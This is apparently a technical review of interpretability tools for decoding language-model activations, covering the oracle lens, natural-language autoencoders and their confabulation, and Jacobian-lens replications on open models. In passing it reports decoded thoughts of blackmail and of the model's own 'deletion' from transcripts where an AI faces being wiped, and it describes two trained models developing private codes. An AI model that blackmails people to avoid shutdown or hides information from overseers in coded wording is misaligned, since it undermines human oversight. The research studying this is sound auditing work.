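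### From listed words to proposed phrases

There are far too many phrases to build a template for each one. The oracle lens uses two additional trained models instead. Gurnee and colleagues built an oracle lens for Haiku 4.5.

The researchers train the first model, a reconstructor, on phrases from the assistant's responses, each paired with a template vector. It learns to estimate a new phrase's template vector without example passages. The researchers then freeze it.

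The second model, the oracle, receives an activation h and proposes K phrases. The reconstructor R turns each phrase p into a vector, and a fitting step finds the nonnegative weights c that bring the sum closest to the activation:

h ≈ c₁R(p₁) + c₂R(p₂) + … + c_K R(p_K)

Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for proposing phrases whose weighted sum reproduces more of the activation. The reward doesn't depend on whether the phrases are correct, because nobody has a list of correct phrases to compare them with.

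On held-out transcripts, the trained oracle explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance, which is the variance after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight. This figure isn't directly comparable to the J-space component's share of activation variance, which is at most 10% in the paper's main measurements, because those measurements use ordinary variance.

Each published example shows ten four-token phrases. On the blackmail transcript, where the J-lens shows "black", the oracle's phrases include "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases appear at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. When a user describes an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), one phrase is "this dosage be toxic". On a piece of buggy code, the oracle produces "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which identify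 the mistake and the error it will cause. A list of single tokens could contain "delete", "keys" and "error", but the reader would have to guess how they fit together.

At most positions, the phrases seem to predict upcoming text, such as the rest of a line of code. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often seem to comment on the situation instead. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system will be wiped, one phrase is "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When Gurnee and colleagues let the model continue from that point, it wrote only "2 hours ago". They argue that the difference between the two kinds of phrase must come from the activations, because nothing in the oracle's training distinguishes boundaries from other positions.

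These examples show what the method can produce but not how often it is right. Gurnee and colleagues picked nine prompts and highlighted the most interesting phrases. For two of the prompts, they show the one of five attempts that gave the best reconstruction. They don't report what share of all phrases is false or irrelevant.

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026), an unreviewed evaluation page, reports error rates for another project's "Oracle Lens" on Qwen3.6-27B. The evaluators showed the model code without asking it anything, then decoded a single activation from the end of the file. For one class of bugs, the readouts mentioned the consequence 17 percentage points more often than they did for matched bug-free files. For bugs that cause crashes, they mentioned the hazard 40 points more often, and for bugs that produce a wrong value, there was no difference. The false-alarm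 rate on 24 bug-free files was 0.005. If these figures hold up, such a lens misses many bugs but rarely produces false alarms.

### Describing an activation in free text

Other methods drop the template vectors and have a language model describe the activation in free text. The simplest method inserts the activation into a prompt in place of a word and asks the model what the word means. This can fail without further training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy of a model with no further training produced nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation as input.

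An activation oracle, a different method from the oracle lens, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of these oracles and found that rewording the question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

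In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness as known problems. They add that text inversion makes these oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle can recover the original text from the activation and answer from that, without revealing anything about the model's thinking. Their four changes to the training procedure brought only "marginal" gains in capability.

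It can also be unclear whether the activation was needed. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well.

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study and learn first from summaries written by Claude. Then they train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than guessing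 the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA's text can reflect something the model uses. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, an NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

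But NLAs need a lot of compute. Joint training for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

### How often the descriptions are false

NLAs also confabulate, meaning that they produce claims with no basis in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, since those are verifiable, and found false ones at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

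*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model had to use the NLA's description alone to answer questions about the text and pick the true continuation from ten candidates. It then checked each claim in the description against the text.

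| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions evidently contain a lot of information about the text, but the text doesn't support most of their individual claims. The last column probably overstates how much is invented, because a correct statement about the model's prediction of what comes next, or about an unstated suspicion, would also count as unsupported. Some of the errors are inventions, however. From a text giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

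When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat, but neither result suggests that training for better reconstruction will remove the false claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false sentence can provide that information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) off making implausible claims. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

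Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation again. Of 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% detectably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed content that Dingeto knew to be in the activation. Still, an NLA receives almost no penalty for a wrong detail if the general topic is right.

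A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, seems to contradict this. On Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing names, numbers and quotations damaged reconstruction about three times as much as replacing the general themes, even though about 90% of those specifics were false. Both results could be right, because the post's author replaced all the specifics in a description at once and Dingeto replaced them one at a time. The post covers one model and hasn't been reviewed, but if it is right, false details can carry much of the information the reconstructor uses.

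Dingeto observed how this can happen in small synthetic models where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording gave the reconstructor useful information. With a separately trained reconstructor, reliance on the coded wording dropped from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while reliance on true claims persisted.

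Gurnee and colleagues expect the oracle lens to confabulate less than an NLA for essentially this reason. Its reconstructor is frozen before the oracle's reinforcement learning begins, so the two can't develop a code together. But the oracle can still learn to exploit mistakes the frozen reconstructor already makes, for instance on odd phrases unlike its training data. And if two phrases have nearly the same template vector, training doesn't reward the oracle for choosing the true one.

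They also suggest that the oracle lens reconstructs less than an NLA because it extracts only what is "in the workspace", while the NLA is meant to describe the whole activation. This fits the forum post's finding that about 95% of its NLA's gains in reconstruction were outside the J-space. But a sum of ten template vectors would reconstruct less than free text whatever the workspace contained, so the oracle lens's lower reconstruction isn't evidence for the suggestion.

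Newer NLAs may be more accurate. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to credit descriptions that narrow down the possible activations, even when they don't improve the best single guess. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with extensions that also use several layers and positions. They found that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

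For now, free-text descriptions are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A J-lens readout can also be misleading, but it can't contain an invented singer's name, because every entry is a fixed token whose score is computed directly from the activation.

### Measuring the distance between two workspaces

Adding template vectors to the J-lens's vectors gives a new candidate for the workspace. In their formal appendix, Gurnee and colleagues propose a way to compare such candidates. For a candidate F, let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest point that F can produce with k vectors. The distance between candidates F and G is then

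Δ(F, G) = √ E[ (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² ]

where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. A one-sided version counts only the activations that G fits worse than F does:

D(F → G) = √ E[ max(0, d_G(x) − d_F(x))² ]

If F lies entirely inside G, then D(F → G) is zero.

In the invented model, the lens vectors are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "web" and (1, −1) for "eight". With k = 1, the nearest points to the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so both distances are 1. Adding a fourth vector, (2, 1), reduces the distance for (3, 1) to 0.45 and leaves the other at 1. Δ is then 0.39, and D from the old candidate to the new one is zero.

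The fit improved even though (2, 1) could be either the template for "cobweb" or a direction picked at random. Adding a vector can never make the fit worse, because with k fixed, every combination that was available before is still available. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a growing vocabulary therefore has a well-defined limit. But that limit isn't necessarily the model's workspace. If the vocabulary eventually included a vector close to every direction, the limit would contain every activation, leaving nothing outside the workspace.

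This could happen with meaningful phrases as well as random directions. The feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop lies outside the J-space because no small set of tokens describes it. If someone built a template for the phrase "the loop variable in a countdown loop", the feature might then fall inside, even though the model had not changed.

Δ also compares only the sizes of the errors. Suppose one candidate contains only the direction (1, 0), another contains only (0, 1), and every activation lies on the diagonal, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The two candidates have equal errors, so Δ is zero, and D is zero in both directions, even though the candidates share only the zero vector. Something similar could happen in a real model. The J-space explains so little of each activation that two candidates capturing different 7% shares of the variance would appear almost identical.

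A comparison with random vectors would help with the first problem. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions captures only about half a percent of the squared length of a typical random vector, and doubling the number of directions adds a few hundredths of a percentage point. If phrase templates improved the fit far more than the same number of random vectors with similar statistics, they would be capturing real structure in the activations.

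Even then, the model might not use that structure for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues have clear evidence that the structure explaining the most variance isn't always what the model uses. In the test where the model thinks of an item in a category and names it, they split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, much as they had for the two-hop questions. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, with both changes scaled to the same size. A method that chose vectors only to explain more variance would have favoured the remainder.

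Testing whether an added vector belongs in the workspace therefore requires an intervention. The name-length experiment provided some of this evidence for whole-word templates, with swaps such as Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. A similar test of the oracle lens would swap the vector for a phrase such as "delete keys while iterating" with the vector for a different bug and check whether the model's diagnosis changes. Gurnee and colleagues report no such swaps, so the 31% figure measures how well the phrases fit the activations, not how much the model relies on them.

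## Comparisons with other lenses and replications on open models

The template and oracle lenses add names to the readout, but they don't show how well the original J-lens works for concepts it already has names for. The J-lens replaces dozens of nonlinear layers with a single matrix. Gurnee and colleagues tested it against the logit and tuned lenses on Claude. Other researchers have since rebuilt it on open models with 124 million to 397 billion parameters, with mixed success.

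### What one averaged matrix leaves out

A Jacobian contains slopes, and a slope multiplied by an input gives the output only if the function is a straight line through zero. Functions inside a language model usually aren't. One common example, SiLU, multiplies a number x by its sigmoid, a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with x. This is how slopes perform on it at two inputs:

| x | True output | Slope at x | Slope × x | Average slope × x |
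| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.18 | −1.00 |

Multiplying x by the slope at x = 2 overstates the output by about a quarter, and doing the same at x = −2 gives the wrong sign. Using the average of the two slopes, 0.5, gives an output that is too small at x = 2 and about four times too large in magnitude at x = −2.

For a single input, a linear map can be almost exact. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes how the gradient is computed so that one input's Jacobian nearly reproduces the model's prediction, on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The method treats factors such as the sigmoid as fixed numbers. In the table, this gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 and 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24, both correct. But each map is valid only for its own input, and Gurnee and colleagues gave up this accuracy to get a single map that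 applies to every context.

A variant called the R-lens also holds some of these factors fixed, but averages over texts as the J-lens does. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes both lenses for eight models and describes the R-lens readouts as cleaner in early layers, but doesn't give the measurements.

Averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on the prompt, but it also removes important effects that occur in only a few contexts. If a nudge towards "France" raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in texts that ask for a capital and by 0 elsewhere, and one text in a hundred asks for a capital, the average effect is only 0.01.

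Effects with opposite signs can cancel completely, as they did in the two-coordinate model. Take an invented direction that marks a remark as sarcastic. After a cancelled flight, sarcasm makes the model more likely to write "great", and after a good dinner it makes "great" less likely. If the two effects are +1 and −1 and the contexts are equally common, then

average effect = ½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0

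The lens vector for "great" then has no component along the sarcasm direction, even though sarcasm strongly affects how likely the model is to write "great" in both contexts. The lens could still show "sarcastic" if the same direction makes the model more likely to write that word.

The result also depends on the choice of texts. If 60% of them resemble the cancelled flight, the average effect becomes +0.2. Chance can produce the same figure, because the average of 25 random values of +1 and −1 typically differs from zero by 1/√25 = 0.2. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore treats an effect's coherence across contexts as separate from its magnitude, and checks its predictions on a small probabilistic model and a transformer.

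*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes the J++-lens as a fix. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. In the sarcasm example, weights of +½ and −½ would give 1 instead of the average of 0. This works only if the clustering separates the two contexts, which it may not do if the activation at that position contains little information about the flight or the dinner.

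### The J-space and the space it approximates

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the J-lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He distinguishes the J-space, which is made of lens vectors, from the model's actual "cognitive space", where it stores intermediate results.

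His argument for a cognitive space doesn't depend on any lens. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to hold the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers. If many parts of the model can produce or use a result, sharing one direction for it is efficient. A result that only one circuit produces and only one other reads doesn't need a shared direction.

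This argument doesn't require the directions to match tokens. For example, many models split numbers into digits, so they have no single token for twenty-two, but Nanda expects them to have a direction for it. He also thinks averaging Jacobians gives noisy directions even for concepts with a single-token name. So he expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

Nanda thinks these errors matter more for edits than for readouts, and simple geometry supports him. Suppose a lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction the model uses. The concept's readout score is then 80% of what a perfect vector would give. But ablating along the lens vector removes only 64% of the concept and adds an unrelated component 48% as long as the original. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

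### Three lenses on six prompt sets

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. In each prompt, the model has to compute a known concept that neither appears in the text nor is the predicted next token. The researchers chose only concepts with single-token names.

They measured recovery with pass@k, the fraction of these concepts that appear among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. A concept that ranks 40th at one layer and 3rd at another counts as recovered for k = 5 but not for k = 1. They combined the results over a range of k into one score per lens, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

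The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token was unlikely to recover the concept.

A question whose unstated intermediate step is Mars shows how the lenses typically differ. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

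Nanda attributes the tuned lens's failure to correlation. If "France" in the middle of the model often precedes "Paris" at the top, a map trained to match the top will learn to turn "France" into "Paris". He argues that the Jacobian avoids this because a tiny change doesn't trigger further processing. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since the Jacobian of a prompt that asks for a capital can also turn "France" into "Paris", and averaging over prompts has to remove that effect.

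The pass@k score doesn't penalise wrong entries. With k = 10 and 25 layers, a lens can list up to 250 different tokens at one position, and a single match counts as a success. An auditor usually doesn't know which word to look for, as the researchers did. The score also doesn't reward finding a concept in an early layer. Nanda thinks it may therefore understate the J-lens's practical advantage, since many concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

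The causal tests favour the J-lens too. Gurnee and colleagues ablated each concept's vector and used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved. On multi-hop questions, J-lens vectors had about twice the effect of logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often, on all three sizes of Claude. The other two lenses still had about half the J-lens's effect in the ablation test, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates the difference when it describes them as having almost no use for interventions.

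The order reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, because they didn't design the lens to predict the next token.

An example from Nanda shows why next-token prediction can be a misleading test of a lens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A lens that ranks "plays" first at that token does better on the next-token test but is worse at showing what the model has retrieved.

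A lens can improve its next-token predictions without using the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant term, which is the same for every activation at a given layer.

### Choices in computing the Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the lens on Sonnet 4.5. They tried both the last and the second-to-last layer as the target, and the median as well as the mean. One variant froze the attention pattern, so that a small change could affect the information that moves between positions but not where the model attends. Others included only effects on the same position, or only effects on later ones.

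The results were fairly consistent across variations in the method. Using the mean and the second-to-last layer gave slightly better recovery, and freezing attention sometimes increased the causal effect. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text, or positions before punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage in these same results to its inclusion of later positions, because versions restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only mildly. This fits the basketball example, where the retrieved word is unlikely to come next but may well come later. He adds that, according to Anthropic's researchers, even the single-position version gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers.

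Only a few pairs of source and target positions may contribute much to the Jacobian lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobians' energy, a measure of their size, is concentrated where the two positions coincide and along a few lines at particular positions. It proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs and treating the others as noise.

The J-lens needs little data. On Sonnet 4.5 it beat both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and using up to 1,000 improved it modestly. Nanda and his collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs. It did reasonably well in their tests, though they didn't check it closely.

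Lower layers may need more prompts than higher ones. An independent cost analysis on GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, found that the error in the Jacobian fell with the square root of the number of prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

In the same analysis, a full readout from a single layer added about 17% to the computation for each token, mostly because the unembedding step scores the whole vocabulary. Scoring 1,000 chosen tokens at five layers added less than 2%. Continuous monitoring of a model this small therefore adds little computation only if someone chooses the tokens to watch in advance.

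Researchers can also download a lens that has already been fitted. By July 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offered J-lenses for 12 models (Lin and Chanin, *Welcome to the J-Space*, 2026). But each lens is specific to one version of a model, as *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, points out. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, examined an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens had been fitted on the base model, so the study fitted its own on 100 sequences.

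### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They rewrote the six prompt sets to suit the model's abilities. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the hidden concept's rank, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. The harmonic mean is lenient, because a concept that ranks first on one prompt and 1,000th on another gets a mean of about 2.

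| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Association | Poor scores, but relevant tokens ranked well on inspection, so Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multi-hop | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The multi-hop result matters most, because these questions provide the main evidence that models reason through lens vectors. On Claude, swapping the intermediate took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, which suggested that the model computes the answer from the intermediate. Nanda didn't find this earlier effect on Qwen. He suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple linear way. Changing "France" could then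 change "Paris" without a reasoning step. His explanation is plausible but needs to be tested on harder questions.

Nanda says the failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the experiment or from Qwen being a weaker model. In other experiments, swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think of something had moderate success in changing the readout. He concludes that the core claims replicate. I would conclude more narrowly that the J-lens finds usable concept vectors in a model Anthropic didn't build, but that the evidence for multi-step reasoning is much weaker on Qwen than on Claude.

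The replication also found something that would have been hard to find on Claude. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, among them 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). These phrases appeared in the readout for ambiguous text, such as the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", and were followed shortly afterwards by "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became much less prominent.

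Steering against these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay, but ablating them had little effect. The steering test used only two prompts per category, chosen because the phrases were prominent on them. Nanda calls the results preliminary. He suspects that other models represent the same idea but have no single token for it, in which case the J-lens couldn't show it by name.

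### What the GPT-2 tests measured

An independent test on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, seems to contradict Anthropic's results. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium it did better at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. The implementation looks sound, because it matched the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_ℓ, and its derivatives agreed with numerical estimates to about one part in a million. Computing the lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

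The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. But the J-lens was also the worst next-token predictor on Sonnet 4.5, even though it was the best at finding hidden concepts there. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found to work reasonably well on that model.

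In a second measurement, which is harder to dismiss, the tester scored the lenses at layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats at each distance, or a factor of several thousand in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to about 7.3 at the farthest. One might have expected the J-lens to do well here, because it includes effects on later positions.

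This is good evidence that the J-lens can't predict text on GPT-2. It is weaker evidence about whether the lens can read concepts, because much of ordinary text consists of punctuation and words like "the", which are likely almost everywhere, whatever concept is active. A lens could rank "basketball" correctly and still get a terrible score for giving "the" a low probability.

Next-token scores can be misleading, as one of the tester's own checks shows. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But it improved its score by giving nearly the same answer to every prompt. Across all 60 prompts, the altered lens produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

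Leaving out the first tokens of each text mattered far more here than on Sonnet 4.5. Excluding the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still lost the comparison at every layer. Early positions often have unusually large activations, and an average is sensitive to outliers. So the robustness to this choice that Gurnee and colleagues found on Claude doesn't carry over to every model.

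The cost analysis on GPT-2 medium also found that the unmodified J-lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. It traced the problem to a few dominant directions in the Jacobian, which gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix helped at all layers:

(J_ℓ + λI) · h_ℓ = J_ℓ h_ℓ + λh_ℓ

The second term is what the logit lens decodes, so a larger λ makes the J-lens more like the logit lens. Some improvement is therefore unsurprising where the logit lens outperforms the J-lens. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294 against 0.275 for the logit lens alone, so the Jacobian must have contributed something, although the difference is small and some of the analysis used only 32 samples.

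Neither analysis included questions with a known hidden concept, so neither tested whether the J-lens can read such concepts in GPT-2. Models this small may not form many of them.

### Smaller Qwen and Gemma models

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on a laptop, covers Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion. Its documentation lists five of six findings as reproduced. That count is generous, because one of the five is a check that the code works and another is a set of anecdotes about what the models "want".

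For a prompt about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens readout at layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, six layers earlier than with the logit lens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2nd and 4th at layers 7 to 13, while it did not appear near the top of the logit lens readout until about layer 22.

"Paris" is the answer in this example, so finding it early doesn't show an intermediate step. The Eiffel Tower is also so closely associated with Paris that a model could link the two without going through France. The better evidence is that "France" ranked first at layer 6 of the small Qwen, just before "Paris" appeared.

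*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's next token. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time at layer 19, against 2.7% for the logit lens. On Gemma 2 9B, the rates over layers 19 to 26 were 11–14% for the J-lens and 6–8% for the logit lens. Together with the GPT-2 results, these figures could suggest that the J-lens improves with model size. But Gurnee and colleagues found it the worst next-token predictor on Sonnet 4.5, so size can't be the whole explanation.

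Swaps worked on these models, but often weren't specific. Replacing the France vector with the China vector changed the models' answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency. As a control, the same edit should leave questions about Germany alone:

| Model | Effect of the France–China swap on Germany's capital |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008 |
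| Qwen2.5-7B | "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | "Beijing" rose to 0.72, replacing "Berlin" |

On two of the three models, the France vector evidently contained much of the concept "European country". A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that a lens vector represents exactly the concept in its label. Checking a related concept that the swap should leave unchanged is a useful control.

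The selectivity finding, that removing J-space content harms flexible reasoning but leaves routine processing mostly intact, did not reproduce. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating 40 directions derived from the J-space lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, only slightly more than the 31.8% drop from ablating random directions. Routine abilities fell by 17.4% when the J-space directions were ablated and by 42.9% when random ones were.

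The ablation isn't a direct refutation because it removed the same 40 directions everywhere, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the most active lens vectors at each position. A second attempt, on the Qwen models, also chose them at each position but still produced no selective loss of reasoning. *JLence* suggests that selectivity may appear only in much larger models. Testing that would require the original ablation procedure on a large open model, with random directions as a control.

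## Number words and early layers: missing content or a lens that cannot read it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swaps between number words failed in every trial and that readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise. In both cases, the model may have no workspace content, or it may have content that the J-lens can't find.

### One swap across sixteen functions

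Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many operations can use the same lens vector. They prompted the model for different facts about one argument, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Then they swapped the France vector for the China vector at every token position over a band of middle layers, making the same edit for every prompt. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

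The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four functions and four arguments. Each argument was replaced with each of the other three, which gave twelve ordered pairs per function and 192 trials in total. A trial succeeded if the answer for the replacement became the model's top prediction, which happened in 76 trials (40%).

That average depends heavily on the choice of categories. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials (88%), and number swaps in none of 48. The other 34 successes came from months, where swaps sometimes worked, and animals, where they rarely did.

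The success rates on the two-hop questions were 54% for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but these too might be very different on a set with more countries or more numbers. With only 50 questions, each rate has a sampling error of about ±13 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be much smaller or larger than 16 points.

When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer that matched the replacement often ranked lower down. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. Gurnee and colleagues think the ordinary swap often moves the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

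Nanda notes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (the LessWrong forum version of his commentary) that an edit along an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also adds more of the vector's error.

The 48 failures on number words are weaker evidence than 48 independent failures would be, because they involve only four words and four functions. The trials reuse the same few vectors, so one badly estimated vector could cause many failures.

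### Workspace loading

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that would predict which swaps work. They defined a concept's workspace loading as the cosine similarity between the activation h and the concept's lens vector v:

loading = ⟨v,h⟩ / (‖v‖ · ‖h‖)

The loading was averaged over the position of the argument and the position where the answer was read, in a run without any edit. A loading of zero means the activation has no component along the lens vector. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. Across all trials, swaps were more successful when the original argument had a higher loading.

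Part of this relationship follows from how the swap works. Suppose the activation contains the amounts c_a and c_b of the two lens vectors v_a and v_b. Exchanging the amounts changes the activation by

h′ − h = (c_a − c_b) · (v_b − v_a)

The edit is therefore proportional to the difference between the two amounts. In the invented spider-and-ant example, the amounts were 3 and 0.5, so the swap added 2.5 times the vector v_b − v_a. If they had been 0.4 and 0.3, the swap would have added 0.1 times that vector, an edit 25 times smaller. The model would then probably keep its old answer, even if it uses these directions.

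When an activation contains little of a concept, swapping that concept tends to make only a small edit, and doubling the edit still leaves it small. A useful control would add the same multiple of v_b − v_a for numbers as for countries, whatever the activation already contained. If this also failed on numbers, the small size of the original edits could no longer explain the failure. If it worked, the result would need careful interpretation, because a large enough edit could make the model use a direction it normally ignores.

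### Do small numbers bypass the workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, perhaps in specialised circuits that don't need a shared representation. Or it may have a shared representation of "seven" that doesn't align with the lens vector for the token "seven". In that case numbers would be in the workspace, but the lens would fail to detect them.

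Their arithmetic experiments provide some evidence. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 first ranks top about 71% of the way up the model, 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers.

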